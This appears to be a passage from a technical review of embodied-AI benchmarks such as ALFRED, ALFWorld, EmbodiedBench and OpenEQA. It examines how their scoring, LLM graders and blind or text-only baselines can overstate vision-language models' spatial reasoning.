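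The biggest improvement came from the list of past actions and seen objects, which raised the success rate in unseen validation rooms from 24.7% to 40.2%. Without it, the model would wash a lettuce and then, when told to "put the washed lettuce into the refrigerator", start washing it again. Remembering past actions helps with household tasks, but it is not spatial reasoning.

Zhai and colleagues also examined the failures of FLARE, a planner that learns from a few examples. On tasks that needed more than seven steps, 68.7% of FLARE's failures came from a wrong plan, and the rest came from navigation, recognition and handling errors. For systems of this kind, ALFRED largely tests planning.

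### When text replaces the camera

Other versions of ALFRED make the agent's job easier by describing the room in words. The best known, ALFWorld, turns ALFRED's tasks into text games. A team that included two of ALFRED's creators released it in 2021. The agent reads which objects are at its current location and chooses from a list of possible actions, such as "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4".

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, solved ALFWorld with a short script that uses no AI. The script counts how often each type of object appears in each place in the training games, then visits those places from most to least frequent. At each stop, it checks only whether the target is there. Once it finds the target, it follows the template for that task type. The script solved all 134 games set in unseen rooms, in 9.7 steps on average. The expert program that comes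 with ALFWorld solves 90.3% of them.

A version of the script that reads only the action list, not the room descriptions, also solved every game, because the list offers "take bowl 1" only where there is a bowl. When Chen and Chen added false entries to the list so that every location seemed to offer the target, this version's success rate fell to 18.7%, while the version that reads the descriptions stayed at 100%.

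They ran similar tests on language models trained for ALFWorld. The best one, a model with seven billion parameters, solved 91.8% of the unseen games. Some of its other results were:

- 74.6% when every description of the room was blank
- 83.6% when the action list had false entries
- 23.9% with both changes
- 64.9% when the instruction named a wrong location for the target

This model does use the descriptions, since it performs fairly well when the list is unreliable. But a model that didn't use them could also score 91.8%. The model also rarely detects failed actions, retrying after only 13 of 403 silent failures.

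Chen and Chen acknowledge that a model may do badly on their tests because false entries and silent failures never occur in training, rather than because it ignores its input. They recommend reporting success rates on such benchmarks alongside the score of a simple script and a score with a disturbed interface.

Other researchers replace more of the agent's perception with text or symbols. *NeSyPr* (2025) converts ALFWorld's descriptions and actions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. *AgentSpec* (2026) uses seven ALFRED tasks, one of each type, and gives the agent camera images and a list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres. With seven tasks, one lucky success raises the success rate by about 14 percentage points.

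### The agent that did better without images

*EmbodiedBench* (2025) is a widely used set of four tests for vision-language models. One of them, EB-ALFRED, consists of 300 adapted ALFRED tasks. The model chooses from a list of 171 to 298 actions, depending on the objects in the room, such as "find an apple" or "pick up the apple". It does not steer the agent or mark pixels, and the "find" action handles navigation. After each action, the model receives a message on whether the action worked and, if not, a possible reason.

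EmbodiedBench includes a version of the test without images, in which the model still gets the list of actions and the messages. This gives the model more information than an ordinary blind baseline would. The table gives the success rates of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Test | With images | Without images | Vision gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 56.3% | 58.0% | −1.7 points |
| EB-Habitat (household rearrangement) | 59.0% | 56.0% | +3.0 points |
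| EB-Navigation (moving to an object in small steps) | 57.7% | 17.4% | +40.3 points |
| EB-Manipulation (controlling a robot arm) | 28.9% | 16.2% | +12.7 points |

On EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o completed only five more of the 300 tasks without images than with them, so the images probably made no difference. The smaller GPT-4o mini did clearly better without images, scoring 31.3% against 24.0% with them, possibly because the images distracted it.

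The list of actions names the objects in the room, the "find" action takes the agent to them, and the messages describe what went wrong. The text therefore already provides most of the information the camera could. When the researchers removed the messages instead, GPT-4o's score on the simplest 50 tasks fell by ten points. Only 4% of the GPT-4o failures they examined on EB-ALFRED came from misperceiving the scene.

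The models in this comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may make better use of images. But the benchmark will not require vision as long as the text is sufficient. The best score in the paper's later version, 67.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, should therefore count as evidence of planning from text, unless a run without images shows otherwise. GPT-4o's score on EB-Navigation depended heavily on the images, so it is unlikely that the model could not use its camera.

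*HODAgent* (2026) reports that a redesigned agent scored nine points higher than the original on EB-Navigation but completed only two more tasks on EB-ALFRED, where the score rose from 34.3% to 35.0%.

These variants differ from ALFRED in difficulty, and their scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's. The limits differ too. The original allows 1,000 actions and EB-ALFRED allows 30, though a single EB-ALFRED action can include a whole walk across the room. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists* (2026) runs nine recent models on ALFRED tasks and allows each one eight rounds of decisions, 120 actions and 20 minutes. Anyone quoting an ALFRED score should state the version, the text the agent received, and the limits.

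### Directions that nobody checks

ALFRED's instructions are full of spatial words. In one Pick & Place task, a worker describes the watch as being to the right of the remote and ends by telling the agent to put it on the "front left" corner of the coffee table. The final check tests only whether a watch is on a coffee table, so an agent that puts it on the back right corner also gets full marks. If the room had two watches or two coffee tables, any watch on any coffee table would pass.

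In Shridhar and colleagues' example of the rule, any heated potato slice on any counter top counts. Qian and colleagues use the rule to simplify their system, ESCAPE, which needs to recognise only types of object and does not have to tell one counter from another.

Each task's settings cannot support a stricter check because they specify only types of object and a type of destination, not a particular table or a position on it. Crowdworkers added phrases such as "on the right" afterwards to describe one demonstration, and the goal conditions do not include them.

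The three descriptions of the same Clean & Place demonstration show how loosely the wording and the score are connected:

- One goal is to put a clean rag on the top shelf of a rack.
- Another is to wash a pink towel and put it back on the shelf.
- The third is only "Clean a red cloth".

The same final check applies to all three goals. It does not test for the words "top", "pink" and "red", and it requires a destination that the third goal does not mention. An agent given only the third goal could follow it exactly, leave the cloth in the sink and fail.

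Adjectives that identify a particular object can be treated the same way. In Zhai and colleagues' example, the instruction is to put a washed potato slice on the white table. The simulator has no "white table" category, so AtomTree chooses from the types of table observed in the room. If there is only a dining table, this works and the colour doesn't matter. If the room has a white dining table and a brown one, putting the slice on either would pass the check.

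ALFRED comes closest to testing spatial language in the sub-goal of going to a place. *DAIL* (2025) trains and tests agents on this sub-goal alone. One of its sample instructions directs the agent to the far side of a couch and uses a table and a door to identify that side. But "left" and "right" in such instructions mostly refer to the agent's own left and right, because workers wrote the instructions while watching video from the agent's camera. ALFRED's rooms contain no people, so an agent never has to work out what is on someone else's left.

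Some EmbodiedBench tasks do identify an object by its location relative to others. The Stanford AIMS Lab reproduces one in which the agent must move a strawberry from one counter to the right-hand receptacle of the counter on the left. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the left drawer and failed, so a spatial word did affect the score here. The task does not state the viewpoint for judging left and right.

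On EB-Habitat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 96% of the basic tasks but 38% of the spatial ones, and GPT-4o completed 86% and 36%. Without images, GPT-4o still completed 34% of the spatial tasks. This may be because the model chooses from a list of named actions, so it can sometimes match the wording of the instruction to a name on the list instead of working out which side is which. Each group has only 50 tasks, so a two-point gap is a single task.

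### What an agent still has to do in space

In the original version of ALFRED, an agent has no "find" action and no list of objects, so it must search the room, remember where things are, get close enough to reach them and mark them in the image. These requirements support the case for ALFRED as a spatial test, and there is good evidence that they matter.

ESCAPE keeps an overhead map of the room, divided into 25-centimetre squares, and updates it with every new image. When Qian and colleagues removed the part that carries the map over from one step to the next, the success rate in unseen validation rooms fell from 61.3% to 27.2%, and the path-weighted score fell from 38.1% to 9.5%. Using perfect object outlines from the simulator raised the success rate only to 63.8%, so keeping track of where things are mattered far more than recognising them more accurately.

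This is a real spatial ability, but much of it is built into the program. To update the map, ESCAPE uses a formula that includes the camera's properties to calculate where each point in the room should appear in the camera image. That calculation relates the agent's view to a view from above, which resembles perspective-taking. The agent does not have to learn or reason out this step, so a high ALFRED score is no evidence that a vision-language model could do it unaided.

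Another argument for path weighting is that it rewards agents for following directions. If an instruction mentions the counter to the right of the stove, an agent that goes straight there takes fewer actions than one that searches the whole kitchen. Understanding "right" can therefore raise the path-weighted score, even though the final check does not depend on the word.

The published scores make it possible to estimate how much directions actually help. Dividing a system's path-weighted score by its success rate gives the average efficiency of its successful episodes, where 1 means no more actions than the demonstration. In unseen rooms, the results are:

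| System | With step-by-step instructions | With the goal alone |
|---|---|---|
| FILM | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| CAPEAM | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Prompter | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| DISCO | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| ESCAPE | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The step-by-step instructions made almost no difference to the systems' routes and raised their success rates by only two to five points. The route comparison is slightly rough, because a system may complete different tasks with and without the instructions. But efficiency nearly doubled from FILM to ESCAPE because of better maps and planning.

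The way ESCAPE searches explains much of this. It converts the instructions into a list of sub-tasks, such as "pick up the potato". Until it has seen a potato, it walks to randomly chosen free spots in the room. Once it has seen one, it takes the shortest route to it, and it stops early if a closer potato comes into view. It does not use phrases such as "turn left at the fridge" to navigate.

People, who could use the directions, had an efficiency of 0.94 in their 100 tasks. An agent that follows directions could therefore get a higher path-weighted score than ESCAPE. The gain is small because every ALFRED scene is a single room, where even a random search soon finds an object such as a potato. Ignoring a direction like "the second door on the left" would lower an agent's score much more in a building with many rooms.

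## Scoring free-form answers: OpenEQA

A program can score ALFRED because the simulator stores the state of every object. OpenEQA answers are free text, and two different answers can both be right. For example, someone looking for a misplaced Starbucks drink could correctly be told that it is near the front whiteboard or on the second table from the front. Majumdar and colleagues therefore have a language model grade each answer, so the reliability of an OpenEQA score is limited by how well that model grades.

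### Writing and checking the questions

The tours come from two collections, ScanNet and HM3D. For 100 ScanNet scenes, such as bedrooms and offices, the researchers used the first 30 seconds of a recording that a person had made there. HM3D has scans but no recordings, so a program produced the tours. It chose two points more than ten metres apart with a winding route between them, and a virtual camera followed the route, stopping every metre to turn by up to 180 degrees. The researchers then watched these tours and threw out any in which the camera faced a wall for long stretches.

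Eight AI researchers wrote the questions. In an earlier trial, people's questions had fallen into seven categories, so the researchers wrote two questions per category for each tour. Two other people then watched the tour and either answered each question or marked it as ambiguous or unanswerable. A question was removed if either person marked it this way. Majumdar and colleagues call the questions crowd-sourced, but all eight writers were specialists, and other users might ask different things.

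| Category | Example | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | What object is on top of the work desk? | shelf |
| Attribute recognition | What color is the task chair? | black |
| Object state recognition | Is the plastic water bottle open? | no |
| Object localization | Where is the standing lamp? | next to the bed in the bedroom |
| Spatial understanding | Which object is closer to the window, the bed or the trash can? | bed |
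| Functional reasoning | The closet is full. Where can I store a suitcase in this room? | under the bed |
| World knowledge | Were students here lately? | yes |

Each category has between 213 and 263 of the 1,636 questions. The labels are loose, so each category's score only roughly measures the skill it is named after. For example, "Is the table in the living room clean?" counts as spatial understanding, and a question about whether an outside door is open counts as attribute recognition, even though object states have their own category.

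Localization questions often have several right answers, since a toaster can be both to the right of the stove and to the left of the fridge. Two more people therefore wrote two answers each, bringing every localization question to five accepted answers.

The number of homes is unclear because the main paper gives 87 HM3D scenes and its supplement gives 63. *3D-Mem* (2024), which describes a memory system for embodied agents, puts the total for both collections at 152 scenes. That fits the lower figure better, since ScanNet would then supply 89 of its 100 scenes. The active setting has 557 questions, or about nine per home if there are 63 homes, so one unusual home can affect about nine answers.

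### From grades to a score

The grader receives the question, the accepted answers and the agent's answer, but no images. It returns a whole number from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the answer perfectly matches an accepted one, and a 1 means that it is completely different. LLM-Match converts each grade to a share of full credit and takes the average over N questions:

LLM-Match = (1/N) × Σ (grade − 1)/4 × 100%

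Suppose an agent answers five questions and gets the grades 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each grade and dividing by 4 gives credits of 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, which average 50%. Because of the subtraction, an agent with only wrong answers scores 0%.

An agent that got a 3 on all five questions would also score 50%, without any fully correct answers. LLM-Match is therefore not the percentage of questions answered correctly, and a team that publishes it should also publish how many answers got each grade.

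In the active setting, an efficiency score multiplies each credit by a path factor:

efficiency = (1/N) × Σ (grade − 1)/4 × L* / max(L*, L) × 100%

L is the number of actions the agent took, and L* is the number in the recorded tour of the same home. Here are the same five grades with invented path lengths:

| Grade | Credit | L* | L | Path factor | Credit × factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
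| 5 | 1 | 200 | 800 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 200 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 300 | 0.67 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.5, so the efficiency score is 30%.

The formula resembles ALFRED's path weighting, but the reference route is much easier to match. ALFRED's planner went straight to each object, while OpenEQA's tours were recorded before the questions were written and include many turns to look around. An agent that searches sensibly can easily match them. Majumdar and colleagues write that scores above 100% are possible in theory because the tours are not optimal, but their formula prevents this because the path factor never exceeds 1.

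The formula also rewards guessing. An agent that answers without moving has a path factor of 1, so its efficiency equals its LLM-Match score. The blind GPT-4 baseline scored 35.5% on LLM-Match for the active questions, so its efficiency would also be 35.5%, although the published table leaves that cell empty. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, had an efficiency of only 7.5% because its exploration program toured the home without regard to the question. An efficiency score below about 35% is therefore worse than the blind baseline's.

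### How closely the grader agrees with people

Majumdar and colleagues tested the grader, GPT-4, on answers to 300 questions. One hundred of the answers came from a blind language model, 100 from GPT-4V and 100 from people. Four human graders marked all 300 on a similar scale without knowing the source. The researchers compared the marks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two graders put the answers in the same order and around 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.909 between GPT-4 and the human graders, and ranged from 0.91 to 0.93 among the human graders.

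This is good evidence that GPT-4 ranks answers much as people do, but not much evidence about whether its marks are too high or too low. If a grader gave every middling answer one point more than people do, it would still rank the answers in nearly the same order, but each extra point would add 25 percentage points to the credit for that question. Mixing human answers with blind guesses also makes agreement easier, because they differ greatly in quality. On GPT-4V's answers alone, the correlation was still high, at 0.88.

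The choice of grader matters. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 graded GPT-4V's answers, their marks had correlations of only 0.61 and 0.63 with human marks. (The paper's text gives 0.66 and 0.68, but its table shows that these figures are for agreement with GPT-4, not with humans.) The researchers recommended using only GPT-4 as the grader, though they expected later models to do better.

They also varied the grader's instructions, for example by calling it a "professional evaluator" or by awarding a 5 to any response that contains the correct answer. The correlations between versions were all at least 0.95. As before, this shows that the order of the scores is stable, but the average may not be, since the more lenient definition of a 5 could well raise all the scores.

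Tests of model graders on other tasks give mixed results:

- In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a model judged how far five answers to the same question agreed with one another. It gave the same mark as human experts 66% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time. The average error was 0.49 points, which on OpenEQA's scale would be about 12 percentage points per answer, though such errors partly cancel out over many questions.
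- In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a model only had to decide whether an answer was equivalent to a reference answer. It agreed with a human reviewer in 120 of 124 cases.
- In *HealMed* (2026), a model and medical experts marked answers on five-point scales. The model came within one point of the experts for 96% of the answers in Thai, 89% in Chinese and 64% in Japanese.

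These results suggest that answers are easier to grade reliably as right or wrong than on a five-point scale. They also suggest that anyone who translates OpenEQA or replaces its grader needs to repeat the comparison with human marks.

### What vague and hedged answers earn

In one example in the grader's instructions, the question is who is standing at the table, the accepted answer is "woman", and the agent's answer, "Jessica", gets a 3, or half credit. A grader without images cannot check the name, which indicates only that the person is probably a woman.

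The instructions define grades 1 and 5 but not those in between, so the grading model must decide what grade to give "microwave" when the accepted answer is "two microwaves". A 3, which earns half credit, seems fair for such an answer. But an agent could raise its score by giving general answers that are rarely completely wrong. An agent that got a 3 on every question would score 50%, slightly more than GPT-4V's first result.

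Some vague answers earn full credit. One accepted answer to the question about the standing lamp is "the bedroom". An agent that has never seen the home could guess this and get a 5.

Answers about direction are at particular risk of being misgraded, because a wrong answer may differ from the accepted one by a single word. If the accepted answer is that a lamp is to the left of the bed and the agent puts it on the right, a grader that awards a 3 gives half credit to an answer that sends the user to the wrong side. *FOLBench* (2026) cites research in which language models missed small differences in meaning, such as between "almost all patients" and "every patient", and favoured longer answers over more logical ones. A team can check its grader by swapping "left" and "right" in a few dozen accepted answers and seeing whether the grades fall to 1.

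An agent gets no credit for declining to answer. The first agents often replied that they lacked enough information, and Majumdar and colleagues replaced each such reply with a blind language model's guess. GPT-4 with written descriptions of the tour's images scored 43.6% with these guesses and 29.3% without them. GPT-4V declined less often, about 12% of the time, and would have lost only about three points without them. Some published scores for agents given visual information therefore partly reflect blind guessing. The score also doesn't reflect that a user looking for lost keys might prefer "I don't know" to a confident guess.

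### The first results

The first tests, in 2024, covered blind models and three kinds of agent. In the first kind, a language model received captions of the tour's images. In the second, it received a list of the objects in the scene with their positions. In the third, the model received the images directly. GPT-4V, an agent of the third kind, did best, scoring 49.6% in the episodic-memory setting with 50 images from the tour. GPT-4 without images scored 33.5%, and people who watched the same tours scored 86.8%.

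The conference version of the paper tested GPT-4V on only 500 questions because of limits on access to the model. A later version, which Majumdar and colleagues released through Meta, covers all of them. The table shows LLM-Match in the episodic-memory setting:

| Category | Blind GPT-4 | GPT-4V, 500 questions | GPT-4V, all questions | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 15.4% | 43.4% | 51.4% | 87.9% |
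| Object localization | 20.3% | 42.0% | 53.3% | 77.3% |
| Attribute recognition | 31.5% | 57.2% | 65.2% | 87.9% |
| Spatial understanding | 31.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 86.7% |
| Object state recognition | 51.0% | 63.2% | 57.7% | 98.7% |
| Functional reasoning | 52.2% | 57.4% | 63.8% | 81.8% |
| World knowledge | 34.2% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 87.2% |
| All | 33.5% | 49.6% | 55.3% | 86.8% |

People score lowest on localization, where a correct answer can match none of the accepted ones. Their overall score of 86.8% is therefore probably close to the highest this grading method allows.

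On spatial understanding, GPT-4V scored only 2.2 points more than blind GPT-4 on the 500 questions. The researchers concluded that on such questions the models of the time were often no better than blind ones, and Meta's announcement described them as nearly "blind". About 70 of the 500 questions were spatial, so the margin of error was about ten points. On all questions, GPT-4V's lead was 11.2 points, which weakens the conclusion, at least for GPT-4V. Spatial understanding was still the category in which GPT-4V was furthest behind people, by 44 points.

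Agents given object positions as text did no better on spatial questions than agents given captions. When the researchers deleted the positions and sizes from one agent's input, its overall score rose from 38.9% to 39.6%. The language models of the time apparently could not use coordinates in this form.

In the active setting, GPT-4V scored 41.8% on a random subset of 184 questions, compared with 35.5% for blind GPT-4 on all 557. On functional reasoning, the blind model outscored GPT-4V, 54.2% to 45.6%. The human score in this setting is 85.1%, the same as for the recorded HM3D tours. The paper describes only people who watched videos, so this figure probably does not measure how well people do when they explore a home themselves.

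Meta's announcement gives 48.5% for GPT-4V and 85.9% for people. The released paper calls these "aggregate" scores without explaining the calculation, but they match the averages of the two settings, which are 48.55% for GPT-4V (from 55.3% and 41.8%) and 85.95% for people (from 86.8% and 85.1%). GPT-4V has three published scores from the same team: 49.6%, 55.3% and 48.5%. The first two differ by about three standard errors, so the choice of questions probably doesn't fully explain the gap. OpenAI may have updated the model between the two runs.

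### Scores in the episodic-memory setting since 2024

Later systems have closed most of the gap to people. *R4* (Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 79.8%, seven points below the human score. Its table also includes figures from Google's own report for GPT-5 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots. *UpstreamQA* (2026) tests GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Other results come second-hand from Wizwand, a website that collects scores from papers. Its page *Embodied Question Answering on OpenEQA EM-EQA Episodes up to 32 frames* lists general-purpose models that receive at most 32 images, and its page *Embodied Question Answering on OpenEQA EM-EQA (LLM-Match)* lists systems that select two or three images per question.

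| System | LLM-Match | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, with reasoning | 55.0% | Sohn and colleagues |
| GPT-4V | 55.3% | Majumdar and colleagues |
| 3D-Mem | 57.2% | Sohn and colleagues |
| GaussExplorer | 57.8% | Wizwand |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.8% | *UpstreamQA* |
| GPT-5 | 64.4% | Sohn and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | *UpstreamQA* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.8% | Wizwand |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 74.1% | Wizwand |
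| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.8% | Wizwand |
| R4 | 79.8% | Sohn and colleagues |
| People | 86.8% | Majumdar and colleagues |

The table does not rank models reliably, because teams choose how many images a model receives, how to word the prompt and whether to replace refusals with guesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears twice, with scores 11 points apart. GPT-4o scores higher than GPT-5, a newer model from the same company, probably because the two were tested differently. A difference of a few points between rows from different sources means little, but the rise from about 50% to between 75% and 80% is too large to come from testing choices alone.

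Using more images does not always improve results. 3D-Mem stores a small set of images that together cover the scene and picks about three for each question. *3D-Mem* reports that this method clearly beat systems that describe the whole scene in captions.

R4 is built around Gemma 3, a small vision-language model with four billion parameters. As the camera moves, other programs outline each object and calculate its position, and Gemma writes a short description of it. All of this goes into a database with the times when the object was in view. If the model is not confident of an answer, it can search the database by description, position or time, read the results and search again. For example, to find what is near a table, it looks up the table and then searches for everything within two metres of it.

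Sohn and colleagues tested each kind of search on 184 questions. Without the database, the model scored 49.8%. Searching by description alone raised this to 56.2% and searching by position alone to 52.7%, but the two together reached 74.7%. Adding time brought the score to 78.6%.

The first agents, by contrast, gained nothing from coordinates. They received a long list of positions and had to do the geometry themselves, while R4's database does it for the model. As with ALFRED's map-building systems, R4's score is therefore evidence about the whole system, not about the language model's own spatial reasoning.

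### Scores in the active setting

Agents in the active setting have improved as well, especially in efficiency:

| System | LLM-Match | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind GPT-4 | 35.5% | 35.5% if it answers at once |
| GPT-4V | 41.8% | 7.5% |
| Explore-EQA | 46.9% | 23.4% |
| MTU3D with GPT-4o | 51.1% | 42.6% |
| 3D-Mem | 52.6% | 42.0% |
| MetaNav | 58.3% | 45.5% |
| R4 | 74.0% | 63.4% |
| People, from recorded tours | 85.1% | not measured |

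The scores for Explore-EQA, MTU3D, 3D-Mem and MetaNav come from *Stop Wandering* (2026), which introduces MetaNav. This agent builds a map as it moves and marks the frontiers, where known free space meets unexplored space. GPT-4o rates how promising each frontier looks for the question. The agent subtracts penalties from this rating for distance and for closeness to recently visited places, then heads for the frontier with the highest total. If several steps reveal almost nothing new, GPT-4o reviews the recent moves and writes advice on what to avoid and what to try next.

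The paper calls 3D-Mem the best earlier system, although R4 had appeared four months before with a much higher score. Someone who read only that paper would think the best active agents are 27 points behind people, when the gap is about 11.

Sohn and colleagues also let five other agents explore the same home and share what they found with the agent that answers. This raised LLM-Match by only 1.1 points, from 72.8% to 73.9% on the 184-question subset, but efficiency rose from 61.5% to 70.1%. The efficiency score presumably counts only the answering agent's actions, so exploration by the other five doesn't lower it.

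Judge models and question sets differ between papers, or are not fully described. *From reactive to cognitive* (2025) keeps the text-only GPT-4 judge and the official instructions for the active setting, while *Stop Wandering* describes its judge only as a "frozen" language model. GPT-4V's score on the 184-question subset had a standard error of 3.2 points, so a 5.7-point lead like MetaNav's over 3D-Mem could be partly luck if both had used that subset.

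The path factor may differ too. The official version counts every action, including turns. *Stop Wandering* describes it as a ratio of path lengths and lets the agent move up to a metre per step. If a team measures distance instead of actions, looking around doesn't lower the agent's score. If teams publish their agents' answers and action logs, others can regrade them with one judge and one formula.

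### Whether the spatial category has caught up

Overall scores cannot settle this, because only about one in seven questions is spatial. If R4 matched people in the other six categories, its overall score of 79.8% would imply a spatial score between 33% and 43%, depending on the category's exact size, which is roughly where GPT-4V was in 2024. R4's real shortfall is probably spread over more categories, and its large gain from searching by position suggests that it answers many spatial questions better than GPT-4V did.

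Some papers that report category scores, such as *UpstreamQA*, cover only object recognition and world knowledge and leave out the spatial category. Among general-purpose models with a published spatial score in the 2024 release, GPT-4V scored highest at 42.6%, ahead of Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision at 37.6% and Claude 3 at 37.0%.

Results on newer question sets make it unlikely that the latest agents answer spatial questions as well as people do, although these sets are not comparable with OpenEQA. In *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), people scored 85.9 on questions about recorded experience, while GPT-5.5 scored 57.7 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56.6. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) describes an agent that correctly answered 77.6% of the questions in HM-EQA, which are about scanned homes, but only 53.8% of those in MT-HM3D, which involve several objects or rooms. On a further set of attribute and spatial questions,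 it succeeded 61.9% of the time.

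## Running the model without images

GPT-4 scored 33.5% on OpenEQA without seeing any images, so part of a model's score with images may also come from guessing. A blind baseline, which runs the same model without images, helps show how much. It takes little compute and needs no access to the model's internals.

### Setting up the run

1. Keep the model, its settings, the questions, the answer options and the scoring unchanged.
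2. Remove the images and everything derived from them, such as captions, object lists and room labels.
3. Tell the model to answer anyway, and count its refusals.
4. Publish the blind score next to the score with images and the score of random guessing.

When removing the images, it is easy to leave in other information that could help the model answer. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), which tests planning with questions about videos, removes both the videos and the data computed from them. Garg and colleagues left the name of the target's room in the prompt, and their blind model correctly answered 65% of the questions about which room something was in. Without another run that omits the name, it is unclear how much of the 65% comes from it.

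Counting refusals as wrong answers can make a model look worse at guessing than it is. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted GPT-4o's blind refusals this way in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, so the model may guess better than their scores suggest.

Some models require an image with every question. *HumanVQA* (2026) gives these models a plain grey picture and gives the others text alone. Other substitutes can distort the result. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model Gemma 3 answered 50% of 300 yes/no questions correctly with no image, the rate expected from guessing. With heavy noise added to the images, it scored 13% because it declined to answer 78% of the questions. Using the noisy images as the no-image baseline would have overstated the contribution of vision by 37 percentage points.

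### What each control isolates

A blind run shows that a model can answer questions without the images, but not why. Simpler controls, most of which use a small neural network or none, help explain this.

| Control | What it receives | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | nothing | a few answers dominate the benchmark |
| Options only | the answer choices | wrong choices are easy to spot |
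| Nearest training question | the question, matched to the most similar one in training | questions recur with the same answers |
| Question-only model | the question | the wording predicts the answer |
| Vision only | the images | the views give away what the question will be about |
| Action history only | the agent's own earlier moves | routes follow a pattern |

The options-only control can reveal a flaw that the blind run misses. Garg and colleagues' model scored 39.0% with only the answer choices, against 33.0% for random guessing. On questions about the order in which objects came into view, it scored 60.3% with only the choices and 43.8% with the question as well. Something about the lists of objects offered as answers must favour the right one.

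### Half of EQA without entering the house

*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* applied several of these controls to EQA and compared them with the trained agents of the time. Its best question-only model turns each word of the question into a list of numbers, averages the lists and uses the average to choose one of 72 answers, so it ignores word order. The table shows the share of the 933 test questions that each system answered correctly, grouped by how many actions away from the target the agent started.

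| System | 10 actions | 30 actions | 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 17.2% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Nearest training question | 48.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Word-averaging model | 50.3% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Das and colleagues' main agent, final version | 50.2% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| Neural Modular Control, best version | 53.6% | 46.2% | 44.3% |

Neural Modular Control, a later agent from the same group, divides a search into sub-goals such as leaving a room. The trained systems, including the earlier versions of both agents, scored between 38.7% and 53.6%. Only one beat the word-averaging model, and only when it started 10 actions from the object. Its three-point lead is about the size of the margin of error.

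The gap between the first two rows explains the result. No single answer is common enough to score well across all questions, but most individual questions have one especially common answer. A model can learn these answers because all but six of the test questions also appear in training. EQA's lenient entropy filter did not prevent this. The word-averaging model scored about 52% on location questions and 53% on colour questions. On preposition questions, the only type about how objects are arranged, it scored 9.1%, probably two right answers out of 22. These questions were hard to answer by guessing, but there were too few of them to affect the total.

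Adding the last five images of the correct route raised the word-averaging model's score by six points, to 56.5%. Agents that had to navigate on their own lost this benefit because they ended up in the wrong places.

### Removing one input at a time

*Shifting the Baseline* trained versions of published models with one or more inputs replaced by zeros, so that each version had the same design and size as the original. To separate answering from navigation, it gave the answering models perfect information, namely the images along the correct route in EQA and a complete overhead map of the objects in IQUAD. The results for unseen scenes are:

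| Input | EQA | IQUAD |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 19.8% | 41.7% |
| Question only | 48.8% | 41.7% |
| Vision only | 44.2% | 43.5% |
| Both | 64.0% | 88.3% |

On IQUAD, a model given only the question did no better than always choosing the most common answer, because rearranging the kitchen for each question had removed the language prior. On EQA, the vision-only score is as informative as the question-only score. The vision-only model was not given the question, but the correct route ends at the object the question asks about, so the last few images show that object's colour and room.

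The two EQA studies differ on how much images can add. *Shifting the Baseline* found a gain of 15 points, and *Blindfold Baselines* found six to ten, depending on the model. In both, models given only the question scored around 50 points.

In the same experiments, some agents navigated better without part of their input. In Room-to-Room, a benchmark in which an agent follows a written route through a scanned building, an agent without images reached the goal on 22.1% of routes in unseen buildings, compared with 19.6% for the full model. The agent without images still had the instructions, its last action and a signal indicating which moves were possible, so it could follow "walk past the bar and turn right" by going forward a typical distance and then turning. In EQA, an agent with images but no question ended 4.11 metres from the target, compared with 4.17 metres for the full model.

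These results do not show that vision is useless for navigation. The six-centimetre difference is trivial, and it suggests that the full model made no use of the question. The Room-to-Room result depends on the training method. The agents above were moved along the correct route during training, whatever they chose to do. When agents followed their own choices instead, and so learned what happens after a mistake, the full model reached 21.8% in unseen buildings and the version without images reached 13.9%. In a third test, finding a fridge, microwave or bin in an unseen kitchen, the full model succeeded 18.1% of the time and no reduced version exceeded 7.5%. These controls are worth running because they can expose a badly trained agent as well as a weak benchmark.

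### Blind before training or blind afterwards

Ilinykh, Emampoor and Dobnik (2022), in *Look and Answer the Question*, repeated the comparison on the EQA questions for Matterport3D's scanned homes. Their model answered 38.0% correctly with images, and a version with no visual component, trained on questions alone, answered 36.2% correctly. The version without vision did better on location questions, 27.8% against 22.2%, but the evaluation set has only 15 distinct location question-answer pairs.

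They also took the model that had trained with images and changed only what it saw during the test:

- 26.6% with images from the wrong house or room
- 24.6% with black images
- 21.1% with random noise

The 36.2% and 24.6% are both scores without visual information, and they give vision gains of 1.8 and 13.4 points. The lower score is partly due to the model never having seen a black image before, and it shows how much this model depends on its images. The higher score shows how much of the benchmark can be solved without images, so it is the fairer baseline for judging the benchmark.

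When testers run a large language model without images, they usually prompt it without training it first. This measures what the model already knows, but it misses patterns that a model could learn from the benchmark's own questions or from training data made with the same templates.

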